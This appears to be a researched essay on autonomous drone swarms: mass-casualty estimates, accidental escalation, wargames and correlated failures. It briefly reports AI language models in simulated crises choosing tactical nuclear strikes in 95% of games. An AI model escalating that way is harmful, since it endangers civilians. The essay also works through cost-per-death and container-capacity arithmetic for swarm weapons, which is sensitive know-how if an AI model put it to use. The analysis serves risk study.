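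The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects robots to become better than soldiers at sparing civilians, partly because a robot has no life to lose and so can hold its fire. Kallenborn replies that robots are valuable too, so they would not be much more cautious than soldiers. That reply is weak for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. A stronger one is that a drone with 15 minutes of battery life can't wait long to see whether someone is a threat. Kallenborn also quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who suggested in 2012 that some limited visual discrimination might arrive within 50 years. That estimate now looks too cautious, since drones in Ukraine reportedly recognise some targets already, although civilians are much harder to recognise than tanks.

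Aguirre wants the same label as Kallenborn but disagrees with him about how well the weapons can distinguish between targets. He thinks autonomous weapons can do this much better than other weapons of mass destruction can, and that they will improve. This worries him, because people who would hesitate to gas a city might be willing to use a weapon that is said to kill only the enemy. If Kallenborn is right, a large swarm would kill civilians even when it worked as designed. On Aguirre's view it would do so only if it malfunctioned, but armies would probably own and use more of these swarms.

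Larger swarms are also harder for humans to control. Kallenborn considers it infeasible to have an operator for every attack drone in a swarm of tens of thousands. The swarms large enough to kill thousands are therefore the least likely to have a person approving each attack.

### The limits Kallenborn concedes

Most swarms don't qualify as weapons of mass destruction even by Kallenborn's account, because they are unarmed or people choose their targets. A fully autonomous swarm with only one armed drone would technically qualify, so he suggests governments calculate a "swarm score" from the number of armed drones and the size and type of their munitions. This score is close to the N × m in the formula above, adjusted for bigger warheads.

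He also concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and easier to defend against. He cites an inventory of 537 systems for countering aerial drones, though he says it is uncertain how well they work. Swarms are also noisy and easy to see. He concludes that they would be poor strategic deterrents compared with nuclear weapons, but could be very effective against infantry or crowds of civilians.

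In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Kallenborn said that a million drones could perhaps do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that he couldn't imagine a swarm matching the largest nuclear weapons. He agreed that nuclear weapons should remain the greater concern. His monograph puts the deaths at Hiroshima at roughly 90,000 to 146,000. If a million drones killed that many people, each death would take between seven and eleven drones. He was speaking loosely, but this ratio is much less alarming than the one Aguirre uses.

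No real attack comes close to these numbers. The nearest example Kallenborn found was in January 2018, when rebels in Syria sent crude drones with bombs against Russian forces. Russia said it stopped them all without injuries, while a rebel group claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, which Kallenborn could not confirm. The number of drones is also unclear. Kallenborn gives 13 in the monograph and ten in the article, and others report 31. The drones were probably not a swarm, because there is no evidence that they communicated with each other.

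### What each death would cost

Aguirre estimates how cheaply an attacker could kill with palm-sized drones like those in *Slaughterbots*. He assumes that mass production could bring the price down to $100 each. If half of them succeed, each death takes two drones and costs $200. He doubles this to pay for delivery, which gives $400 a death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. As a formula:

cost per death = (price of a drone ÷ share that kill someone) × 2

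For comparison, he cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. Killing as many people with his drones would cost $80 million, while a nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, plus billions to develop.

The arithmetic is correct, but the success rate is a guess. The table shows how the result changes with a different success rate, or with drones that cost $500, roughly the price of an FPV drone. The 25% rate is based on Choussat's estimate that three-quarters of drones never reach their targets, and on the generous assumption that each of the others kills someone. The 10% rate is close to Kallenborn's comparison with Hiroshima.

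| Price per drone | Share that kill someone | Cost per death | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% (Aguirre) | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| $100 | 10% | $2,000 | 1,000,000 | $200 million |
| $500 | 25% | $4,000 | 400,000 | $400 million |
| $500 | 10% | $10,000 | 1,000,000 | $1 billion |

The war in Ukraine suggests that Aguirre's 50% is much too high for drones on a battlefield. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. If half of them each killed one person, they would cause 2.25 million deaths, far more than the whole war has. Soldiers have defences, and many of the drones attack vehicles or equipment. Unprepared civilians would be easier to kill, so the rate in a city might be higher, but nobody has good evidence of how much higher.

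A medium-sized state could afford even the most expensive option in the table. But price affects the harm from a malfunction only because an army can keep more drones ready when they are cheap.

### Fitting the drones into a container

Aguirre also says that enough drones for 100,000 deaths could plausibly fit into one 40-foot shipping container. At his success rate, that would take 200,000 drones. Such a container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves 335 cubic centimetres for each drone, about the volume of a soft-drink can. The rotors, battery, camera, computer and explosive would all have to fit into that space, along with any packaging and whatever launches the drone.

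Choussat makes a similar calculation for an existing type of small drone and estimates that one container would hold about 82,700 of them, at 810 cubic centimetres each. Carrying 200,000 drones would take three containers. If only one drone in ten killed someone, killing 100,000 people would take a million drones, which would need thirteen containers.

Weight is less of a problem, but only for very small drones. At 100 grams each, 200,000 drones would weigh 20 tonnes, which a container can carry. The payloads alone of 200,000 FPV drones, at two kilograms each, would weigh 400 tonnes.

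Launching the drones is harder than fitting them into a container. If each can fly for ten minutes, more than 330 would have to leave the container every second for all of them to be in the air together. A slower release would still be dangerous, but people would have more time to take shelter. Aguirre therefore underestimates the space the drones need by a factor of perhaps two or three, and his claim does not cover launching. Needing three containers instead of one would make little difference to a state planning an attack.

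### Whether such weapons need new technology

Choussat argues that building such a weapon would require no new inventions. Drones can already navigate inside buildings and follow people. A weapon meant to kill at random would need only cheap versions of these abilities, combined in one small aircraft. He says armies haven't built one for ethical reasons and because they have better uses for their money. He also expects many deaths to come after the first attack, when survivors cannot safely go out for food or medical care. The formula above leaves out these deaths.

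Combining existing parts can still be a large engineering project. In the 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell said that a crash programme with enough money and talent could produce mass swarms in less than two years, but he knew of no system in which 10,000 drones worked together as a unit. Nobody is known to have demonstrated an armed swarm of that size since, and Swarmer's largest reported test involved 25 drones. This suggests that turning the parts into a weapon takes significant further work, but it doesn't prove Russell wrong, since no government is known to have started such a programme.

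### Could drones threaten humanity?

The largest estimates come from *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a manuscript in which Turchin examines whether drones could kill everyone or nearly everyone. He starts with a deliberately simple model in which there are no defences and every drone reaches its target and kills one person. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion. Small camera drones sold for about $30 when he was writing, so killing everyone would cost at least $300 billion, excluding delivery. He considers this out of reach even for a superpower. Small drones at the time also had a battery life of about ten minutes and a range of only one or two kilometres.

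He takes $100 billion as the most a superpower would spend on such a weapon, which allows $10 a drone if every one succeeds. He thinks manufacturers could reach that price without exotic technology. If half the drones failed and delivery doubled the cost, as Aguirre assumes, the price would have to fall to $2.50.

Turchin ends up with four conditions for a global catastrophe:

- Drones become very cheap, at less than $1 each.
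- Defences lag behind the weapons.
- Governments build swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.
- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, arrives late compared with narrower AI and advances in manufacturing.

He concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war.

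So far, his production forecast has been far too high. He thought advances in manufacturing could allow tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s, but Ukraine planned to buy fewer than five million in 2025.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke use a lower threshold, defining a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They still think swarms are unlikely to cause one in the near term, because making enough of them would be difficult and other means of mass killing are cheaper. The production argument is weaker now that a country at war can buy millions of drones a year, though most of those drones are flown singly by human pilots. The cost argument is about an attacker choosing between weapons, so it has little bearing on accidents.

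Turchin notes that the Soviet Union built about 100 times as many nuclear weapons as it would have needed to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States, because it expected to lose most of them to a first strike or missile defences. He suggests that the same reasoning could lead governments in an arms race to build enormous drone arsenals, which might later attack the wrong targets by accident.

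### From an attack to an accident

Nobody aims a malfunctioning swarm at a crowd, so the conditions for mass killing have to arise some other way. In the 2021 podcast, Kallenborn described one possibility, in which a drone makes a mistake and passes it on to 10,000 others, so that they all make it. He also warned that a swarm could reach a wrong conclusion from pieces of information that were each correct.

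Separate mistakes would probably not be enough. If 1% of the drones in a swarm of 10,000 each hit a wrong target independently and killed one person, 100 people would die. That would be terrible, but it isn't thousands. For a malfunction to approach the estimates above, five things would normally have to be true at once:

- Thousands of armed drones are in the air or ready to launch. If half of them kill one person each, 1,000 deaths take 2,000 drones.
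- The software may attack people, and not only vehicles or equipment.
- Many people are within range and out in the open.
- The same fault affects most of the swarm.
- Nothing stops the drones until most of them have attacked.

No swarm known to be in combat use today is large enough to kill thousands with its weapons alone, but a few drones could cause that many deaths if they hit something dangerous. Kallenborn mentions attacks on chemical plants, where drones could break open containers and release gas over a population. A malfunctioning swarm might do this if it mistook chemical tanks for an enemy fuel depot.

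An army settles most of the five conditions before anything goes wrong. It decides how many drones to buy, whether they may attack people and where to keep them. It also usually gives them the same software, and it may program them to continue when the enemy jams their radios. After that, a single fault could be enough to kill thousands. It would therefore be misleading to treat the conditions as independent chances and calculate, for example, that if each had a one-in-ten chance, all five would coincide only once in 100,000 times.

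Kallenborn describes how an army could defend its own territory by storing armed drones at different places around a city, so that no single strike would destroy them all. When activated, the drones would gather and attack. The population would then always be within their range, even in peacetime.

A government can also change whether a swarm is allowed to attack people. Kallenborn reads Pentagon policy as preventing autonomous weapons from targeting humans without appropriate human judgement, but he points out that the policy is not law and that "appropriate" is vague.

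### Two cases

Suppose a city of 500,000 people expects an invasion, and the army has stored 5,000 single-use drones on the city's rooftops. The drones are allowed to attack anyone moving in a district that their shared map marks as evacuated and occupied by the enemy. One evening, a faulty update marks the whole city this way, and the drones launch. The numbers are invented.

The swarm makes 500 attacks a minute, and half of them kill one person each. With nobody able to stop it, it uses all its drones in ten minutes:

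5,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 2,500 deaths

All five conditions hold: there are thousands of armed drones, they may attack people, the streets are full, every drone has the same wrong map, and no one halts them. People would run indoors, so the later attacks would probably kill fewer. If this halved the deaths in the last five minutes, 1,875 people would still die in total. If the army stopped the swarm after two minutes, it would have made 1,000 attacks and killed 500 people.

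Now suppose everything is the same except that the drones are allowed to attack only armoured vehicles. The city has none, but the software misclassifies 200 buses, lorries and excavators as armoured vehicles. The swarm destroys all 200, killing an average of two people in each, or 400 in total. The other drones find nothing to attack and fly until their batteries run out. The number of vehicles that look like armour limits the harm, so doubling the size of the swarm would not increase it.

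This protection depends on the recognition software. If the update had also made the drones mistake every car for a tank, half of the 5,000 drones might each have destroyed a car with two people in it, killing 5,000 people, twice as many as when the drones were attacking people. An anti-vehicle weapon can also kill people without any such fault. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that Azerbaijan used a version of the Israeli Harpy to blow up a school bus, supposedly because it was carrying soldiers, though the reason remains disputed. A drone that could home in only on the signals of air-defence radars would be safer in a city, because its sensor would not detect a bus.

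## The view that the worst harm is a war started by mistake

People who hold this view worry less about the harm the drones do directly than about how the victims' government responds. A swarm that killed twelve sailors would do little direct harm compared with the cases above, but if the sailors belonged to a nuclear-armed rival whose government mistook the malfunction for an attack, its response could lead to a war that kills millions.

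In the formula used so far, a maker can lower the worst case by building fewer drones or fitting smaller warheads. Those limits offer little protection against an accidental war, because other weapons would do the killing, and the possible harm would depend on how tense relations are and what weapons both sides have. A team of three drones like Swarmer's could start a war if it hit the wrong patrol boat during a crisis, while a much larger swarm that went astray in a remote civil war might kill more people directly but have almost no chance of starting a wider war.

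### How a fault could lead to retaliation

Suppose two nuclear-armed states claim the same strait, and during a crisis each keeps armed drones over it day and night. One evening, the northern state's swarm mistakes a southern patrol boat for a missile boat about to fire. Six drones dive on it and kill twelve sailors. Nobody in the northern state ordered the attack, and its commanders may first hear of it from the southern state.

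Southern officers see six aircraft strike one boat in quick succession. A single stray missile might look like an accident, but coordinated strikes look planned, even when software did all the coordinating. The northern government calls to say that its software failed, but it would say the same if it had attacked on purpose to test the south's reaction. The drones' logs might settle the matter, but the north won't want to show an enemy how a weapon it still relies on chooses its targets.

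Meanwhile, the southern navy has to consider whether more drones are coming. If it wrongly assumes a fault, it could lose more ships. It therefore attacks the northern ships that launch the drones, or its own swarm attacks them automatically under a standing order to protect the fleet. The north has now suffered an attack that somebody may really have ordered, and its leaders have to decide how to respond.

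*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) takes its names for these steps from the scholar James Johnson. He applies them to nuclear war, but they also fit a drone incident. Accidental escalation happens when human and technical failures cause it without a properly informed decision. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders act on false information. In the example, accidental escalation by the northern swarm leads to inadvertent escalation by the southern navy. Johnson also describes catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes the other two into fighting. A third country that learned to spoof the northern drones could try this, and the north would then struggle to prove its innocence.

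In a fictional scenario by the Future of Life Institute, a Chinese drone malfunctions during an exercise and strays into Taiwanese airspace, hurting nobody. Taiwan's command software identifies it as an uncrewed aircraft that can carry weapons and offers the commanders several responses. They choose to shoot it down. The Chinese don't know that this software shares data with an American command system, so they don't know how many governments they are dealing with. The scenario illustrates how a malfunction on one side can lead the other to fire first, though it isn't evidence of how likely such events are.

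Governments have sometimes avoided war after a mistaken attack. In 1999 the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which caused a diplomatic crisis but no war. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, points out that relations between the two countries were fairly friendly then and that China's military was much smaller. He thinks a similar mistake might start a war today.

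Individual officers have also stopped errors from going further. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he did not report one. But people can also make things worse. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American depth charges hit the Soviet submarine B-59, and its captain, who could not reach Moscow, nearly fired a nuclear torpedo.

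### The flash war

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict in which machines on both sides respond to each other faster than people can follow. He models this on the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to Keating, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and regained it in under an hour. Observers blamed trading programs that responded to one another without human intervention. When one program sells, the price falls, and other programs instructed to sell in a falling market push it down further. Each program can follow its instructions correctly and still contribute to a crash that nobody wanted.

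Two opposing drone swarms might start fighting by mistake. For example, a drone on one side could turn sharply to avoid a collision, a drone on the other side could treat the turn as the start of an attack and fire, and the first drone's neighbours could fire back.

Aguirre explains why engineers might be unable to remove this danger. An army wants to predict what its own drones will do, but an enemy who can also predict them can exploit them, so the army has a reason to make them less predictable. It also wants them to react faster than the enemy's drones. If both armies do this, their drones will respond to each other in ways that neither side can foresee, and too fast for anyone to intervene. A drone programmed to hold back in case the fight was a mistake would be more likely to lose.

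An accidental war between swarms would be harder to stop than a market crash. Exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once. In the 2010 crash, an automatic halt stopped trading in the central futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at the most extreme prices. No similar authority can halt the swarms of two hostile armies. An army that halts its swarm alone leaves its forces exposed, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Low prices also help to end a crash by attracting buyers, whereas deaths create pressure for revenge.

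In another respect, the comparison overstates the danger. A share can be traded in a fraction of a second, but a drone flying at 80 km/h needs 15 minutes to cover 20 kilometres. A flash war could therefore spread very quickly among forces already within range of one another, but would then slow down. Attacks on distant bases would mostly still need orders from people. The likelier result is a flash battle, after which two governments have minutes or hours to decide how to respond to dozens of deaths.

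### What wargames can show

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, studied how AI might affect crises between states with conventional forces. They ran a wargame, in which people play governments or commanders in an invented crisis. The players had AI and autonomous systems among their forces and could choose how much autonomy to allow. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

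The players also used the autonomy settings to show the other side that they were serious. This resembles a game of chicken in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the window to prove that he won't swerve. Keating describes a 2019 paper in which Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, applies the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy could have programmed his ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that ran the blockade, without waiting for his order. If the Soviets had believed him, they might have turned back sooner. But a government that increases autonomy to look determined also makes a malfunction more likely at the moment when its opponent is least willing to believe that one has occurred.

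RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game can show only that something is possible. Even if unintended escalation would happen in just one in twenty such crises, RAND could have run the one game in twenty that produced it. The result also depends on how fast the designers assumed the machines would be. Wong describes a more modest purpose for games in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), where she says a good game raises questions and leads players to new insights.

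Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a much larger experiment with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president while an American carrier group faced many small vessels of China's maritime militia near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. The organisers chose at random whether to tell a team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew was well or poorly trained. In the second move, the president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired, causing casualties among the militia. After learning that the weapon had not worked as intended, the teams planned the next step.

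After the misfire, 94% of the teams that had acted aggressively in the first move did so again, and 65% of those that had tried to calm the crisis now chose aggressive actions (margin of error 50% to 78%). Aggressive actions could fall short of war, since the options ran from diplomacy and sanctions to an invasion. Still, most of these teams did not back down, even though they knew their own side had killed people by mistake. China's behaviour after the misfire affected the results, but what the teams had heard about accuracy and training made no measurable difference. Because every team experienced the misfire, the experiment cannot show whether it made them more aggressive.

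A later game reversed the roles. Keating took part in it at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, with congressional-style staffers and China specialists playing senior Chinese generals. They could switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of every Chinese ship in the area and had reached 95% accuracy in tests. All the groups required a person to approve any shot, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel. American politicians demanded revenge, and US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy.

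The players' caution is reassuring, though they faced no real danger. In both games, they belonged to the side whose weapon had failed. The argument that a malfunction could start a war depends much more on whether the victims believe the weapon failed, but the organisers decided the victims' reaction in advance. A better test would present the same attack to several groups playing the victims. Some would hear that a pilot had fired, others that an autonomous swarm had, and others that a swarm had fired and its owner blamed a fault.

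In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne, a scholar of strategy, also had AI models play both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis, and they produced some 760,000 words of reasoning. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report that one side or the other used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his games. They object that such games show how language models behave but teach us nothing about human leaders. Lamparth's team found an example of how models differ from people. The team told older models to simulate a group of either strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and the choice made no significant difference to what the group did.

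These results would matter if an army let a model choose how to retaliate, but even then they depend heavily on the game. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes AI players that found ways to avoid war in two versions of a border crisis. When the organisers gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The organisers ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the models or the design of the game caused the escalation.

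Some experts have looked for ways to make an accident easier to recognise. Participants in a CNAS wargame about drones and uncrewed ships concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused to, according to Breaking Defense. Existing rules fit these machines badly, since an uncrewed ship can't post a lookout as the law of the sea requires. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) proposes that governments share information about such systems under an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. In the strait example, this would give the northern government a way to explain itself that both sides had agreed on in advance, though the south would still have to trust the explanation.

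### Whether a clash would reach nuclear weapons

Most clashes between armed forces do not turn into nuclear wars. Keating notes that the brief 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan was probably the first in which nuclear-armed rivals both used AI-assisted weapons. False information flooded social media and pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions, but neither used a nuclear weapon.

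Maas and colleagues consider AI combined with nuclear weapons much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone. They note that few governments seem seriously interested in automating the decision to launch, so a drone battle would probably not set off nuclear missiles by itself. The danger they describe is less direct, because faster fighting leaves leaders less time to decide and AI can corrupt the information they rely on. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, likewise warn that existing systems could speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information.

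Horowitz describes one way fast conventional fighting could affect nuclear decisions. A government that expects to lose a war within hours may fear it won't have time to make a reasoned choice about its nuclear weapons. It might therefore plan to launch them as soon as it receives warning of an attack, or let officers in the field decide whether to launch. Either policy would make a later mistake more dangerous, including one unrelated to drones.

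He also sets out the case against expecting the worst. Generals want weapons that work, and leaders want to control how far a war goes, so both have reasons not to hand such decisions to machines. He thinks governments will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. That is more reassuring about the United States than about North Korea or Pakistan, which he thinks might be more tempted to automate. He writes that the evidence needed to settle the argument does not exist yet.

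### Aguirre's estimate

Aguirre nevertheless tries to quantify the risk. He cites estimates that the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades is between 0.5% and 20%, and he expects such a war to kill 1 to 7 billion people in its first year. He then supposes that autonomous weapons raise the chance by 10% in relative terms, for example from 5% to 5.5%.

expected deaths = chance of war × relative rise × deaths in the war

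His lowest values give 0.005 × 0.10 × 1 billion = 500,000 deaths. His highest give 0.20 × 0.10 × 7 billion = 140 million, which he rounds up to 150 million. These figures are averages over all possible outcomes. In most outcomes there is no nuclear war and the death toll is zero, while in a few it is in the billions.

Aguirre uses the estimate to answer people who support autonomous weapons because they would spare soldiers. Suppose machines could fight a conventional war that would otherwise kill 50,000 soldiers, and a nuclear war would kill a billion people. Using the machines would then lose more lives on average than it saves if it adds more than 1 in 20,000 to the chance of a nuclear war.

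The sceptical commenter under his post replies that an incident is less likely to escalate if fewer people die at the start. Some evidence supports this. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, and President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate. The RAND game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. But the commenter's argument holds only when the machines destroy one another. In the strait example, the attacker loses six drones, while the side that must decide whether to retaliate loses twelve sailors.

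The commenter also thinks a 10% rise is too pessimistic and that the most reasonable values for the other inputs are near the bottom of Aguirre's ranges. The commenter weighs the expected deaths against the roughly 650,000 lives that automation would save over three decades, according to the estimate described earlier. The table shows how large a rise in the chance of nuclear war would cancel out this saving. The first and last rows use Aguirre's extremes, and the middle two are illustrations.

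| Chance of nuclear war | Deaths in the war | Expected deaths from a 10% rise | Rise that cancels out 650,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% |
| 1% | 1 billion | 1 million | 6.5% |
| 5% | 2 billion | 10 million | 0.65% |
| 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

If the rise is 10%, automation is better only in the first row. The commenter accepts that a rise of this size would outweigh the lives saved, so the two disagree mainly about whether the rise would be 10%. Neither has evidence for a particular figure.

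The number of deaths in a nuclear war is also uncertain. Maas and colleagues cite an American war plan from 1962 that would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the countries it targeted. Deaths would reach billions only if most of the victims starved. Some researchers estimate that smoke from 100 nuclear bombs could reduce American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20 to 40% for five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Others dispute the climate models behind these estimates. If a nuclear war killed 300 million people, Aguirre's lowest figure would fall from 500,000 to 150,000.

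His 10% covers every way autonomous weapons might lead to war, including malfunctions and making governments more willing to start one. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 5%, so that a 10% rise adds half a percentage point. Malfunctions alone would account for this rise if they caused five serious incidents between nuclear powers over the period, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to nuclear war. One such incident would account for a fifth of the rise, and five incidents with a 1 in 100,000 chance each would account for a hundredth of it.

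However, even a tiny chance of nuclear war can outweigh the direct deaths. The rooftop swarm in the earlier example killed 2,500 people. If a nuclear war would kill a billion, an incident that killed nobody but had a 1 in 400,000 chance of starting one would cause the same number of expected deaths. Wargames couldn't be used to measure a chance that small, because the organisers would have to play the same crisis hundreds of thousands of times to expect to see a nuclear war once.

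## Do the drones in a swarm fail separately or together?

Whether a malfunctioning swarm could kill thousands of people depends on how many drones fail at the same time, as well as on how reliable each drone is. If a thousand failures are spread over a thousand launches, each accident involves only one small warhead, but a thousand failures in one launch could cause a massacre. Simultaneous failures also increase the danger of an accidental war, because coordinated strikes look planned.

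### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose, as an illustration, that each of 1,000 drones has a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking a wrong target on any launch. On average, one drone fails per launch. If the failures are independent, meaning that one drone's failure doesn't make another's more likely, the number of failures is usually close to one. About 37% of launches have no failures, and ten or more drones fail in only about one in ten million launches, which is less than once in 20,000 years of daily launches on average.

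Now suppose that every failure has a shared cause, so that either all the drones fail or none do. The average is still one failure per launch, but now all 1,000 drones fail in one launch out of every 1,000, and none fail in the others. With daily launches, the whole swarm would fail about once every three years.

Most real systems have both kinds of failure. Reliability engineers often describe the mixture with the beta-factor model, which splits each unit's chance of failure, p, into two parts:

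shared part = β × p

independent part = (1 − β) × p

Here β (beta) is the fraction of failures whose cause affects every unit at once. If each drone's probability of failing on a launch, p, is 0.001 and β is 10%, the shared part is 0.0001, so all 1,000 drones fail together once in 10,000 launches. The independent part is 0.0009, which adds an average of 0.9 failures per launch and keeps the overall average at one.

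| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Average failures per launch | Ten or more drones fail | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | About once in 10 million launches | Practically never |
| 1% | 1 | Once in 100,000 | Once in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 | Once in 10,000 | Once in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 | Once in 1,000 | Once in 1,000 |

Even a small β therefore makes failure of the whole swarm far more likely, and it limits the benefit of better parts. If a manufacturer halved the independent failures in the 10% case, accidents would fall by nearly half, but the whole swarm would still fail once in 10,000 launches. The army's experience could also mislead it, because after a few hundred launches it would have seen hundreds of single failures and probably no mass failure.

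The value of β for an armed swarm is a guess, because no army is known to have launched such a swarm thousands of times. In the model, a shared failure also always affects every drone, although a single cause can affect only half of them or a tenth.

### What the drones have in common

The most obvious thing drones share is software. Having eight aircraft was no protection when the computers of eight F-22 fighters shut down at the international date line, as described earlier, because all eight ran the same code and crossed the line together.

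Identical drones make the same mistake only when they meet the same circumstances. One drone may see a bus from above in sunshine while another sees it from the side in fog, and their software may misidentify it in only one of these views. If an army spread its drones along a thousand kilometres of front, they would probably meet the conditions that trigger a flaw at different times, and the army could ground the rest after the first accident. Drones in a swarm fly over the same place at the same time, in the same light and weather, so they are more likely to meet those conditions together.

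Many drones also find their position from the same satellites. If an enemy broadcasts a false signal that shifts every drone's position 500 metres to the east, the drones cannot discover the error by comparing positions, because those positions still agree. If the drones all communicate on one radio band, a single jammer can cut all the links, and every drone then follows its lost-link programming at the same moment. A wrong order or map, like the faulty update in the rooftop example, affects every drone that receives it.

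### Evidence from light shows

Drone light show operators have lost many drones at once. The most thorough account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, on a show in Melbourne's Docklands on 14 July 2023. The operator launched 500 quadcopters over Victoria Harbour, and 427 ended up in the water. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a 2024 white paper, gives the older figures of as many as 440 emergency landings in the Yarra River and almost 350 drones lost.

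The shared cause was wind. The manufacturer's limit was 8 metres per second, and the pilot's last reading on the ground was 7. The pilot launched despite knowing that it was probably windier higher up. The wind in the show area reached 18.5 metres per second, and the motors could not hold the drones in place even at full power. At one point, 397 drones signalled simultaneously that they were out of position. Some fell from the upper layers of the formation and hit drones below, which had no sensors for avoiding collisions. The drones received the pilot's command to hold position, but most could not do so and sank into the harbour.

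Independent failures cannot explain such a loss. If each drone had a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the water on an ordinary night, a show with 500 drones would lose about 50, and even that chance is too high, because the pilot had flown more than 30 shows without incident. The pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time, but that evening there were as many as ten. The ATSB ruled out false navigation signals and found no sign that anyone had taken control of the drones.

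TII calls the event a technical glitch and suggests that redundant control systems with machine learning could have reduced the risk. A second controller could not have given the motors more power, but it might have detected the wind and cancelled the show. The ground computer was already displaying the wind speed that the drones measured, but neither pilot knew about this display, which a recent software version had added.

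In a similar failure, 89 of about 1,000 drones fell during a show at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026. The operator, Skymagic, blames an unforeseen change in radio frequency after take-off. According to its statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the change made the drones' positions less accurate, and some of them landed automatically. The pilots stopped the others in the air, then sent them home. Nobody was hurt, but Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* reports that six drones came down on boardwalks and a bridge.

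The ATSB opened an investigation and expected to complete it in the last quarter of 2026, so for now the explanation comes mainly from a company with an interest in the outcome. If that explanation is right, a radio disturbance caused dozens of drones to fail while more than 900 were unharmed. That is far fewer failures than the beta-factor model would predict for a shared cause, and nobody has yet explained the difference publicly. TII also mentions a 2022 show in Perth that lost fifty drones but does not give the cause.

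These accidents are good evidence that one cause can bring down hundreds of drones within minutes, but much weaker evidence about armed swarms. The Melbourne drones each followed a preset path without responding to the others, so they were not a swarm in the sense used here and could not have passed a mistaken target to one another. The failures in Melbourne and Sydney also made drones fall or land, whereas the most dangerous failure of an armed drone is to keep flying and attack the wrong thing. A recognition error might affect a whole swarm as thoroughly as the wind did in Melbourne, but light shows can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

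These cases also cannot provide a failure rate, because newspapers report the shows in which drones fall into a harbour but rarely count the ones that go to plan.

### Errors that pass from drone to drone

A failure can also start in one drone and spread. The Straits Times reports that Russian V2U drones may follow one that attacks out of turn.

Suppose, for illustration, that each drone in a line has a 1% chance of losing sight of the one ahead, and that a drone that does so attacks out of turn, along with every drone behind it. On average, about 0.4 drones would attack out of turn in a line of 10, and about 37 in a line of 100. If the drones did not copy one another's mistakes, the average in the line of 100 would be about one. Each drone loses sight of its neighbour independently, but many can fail together because each follows the one ahead. Real V2U lines are probably short, because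 the cameras have to tell all the colours apart.

Research on robot swarms suggests that a partly broken robot can do more harm than one that has stopped completely. The other robots can usually manage without a stopped robot, but they may act on false information from one that is still transmitting. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a single partly broken robot severely disrupted a whole swarm. The paper studies faults that come and go, such as a wrong position reading when nearby obstacles briefly weaken a robot's satellite signal. The robot shares estimates containing the error with its neighbours, and the group's coordination gradually deteriorates without any robot reporting a fault.

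Their solution gives each robot a second source of information. The robots form a hierarchy under a leader, and each sets up a backup route to the leader that avoids the robot it normally listens to. It then compares the positions that arrive by the two routes, using a statistical test to check whether any difference is more likely if one route is faulty than if both are sound. If so, the robot uses the backup until the fault goes away.

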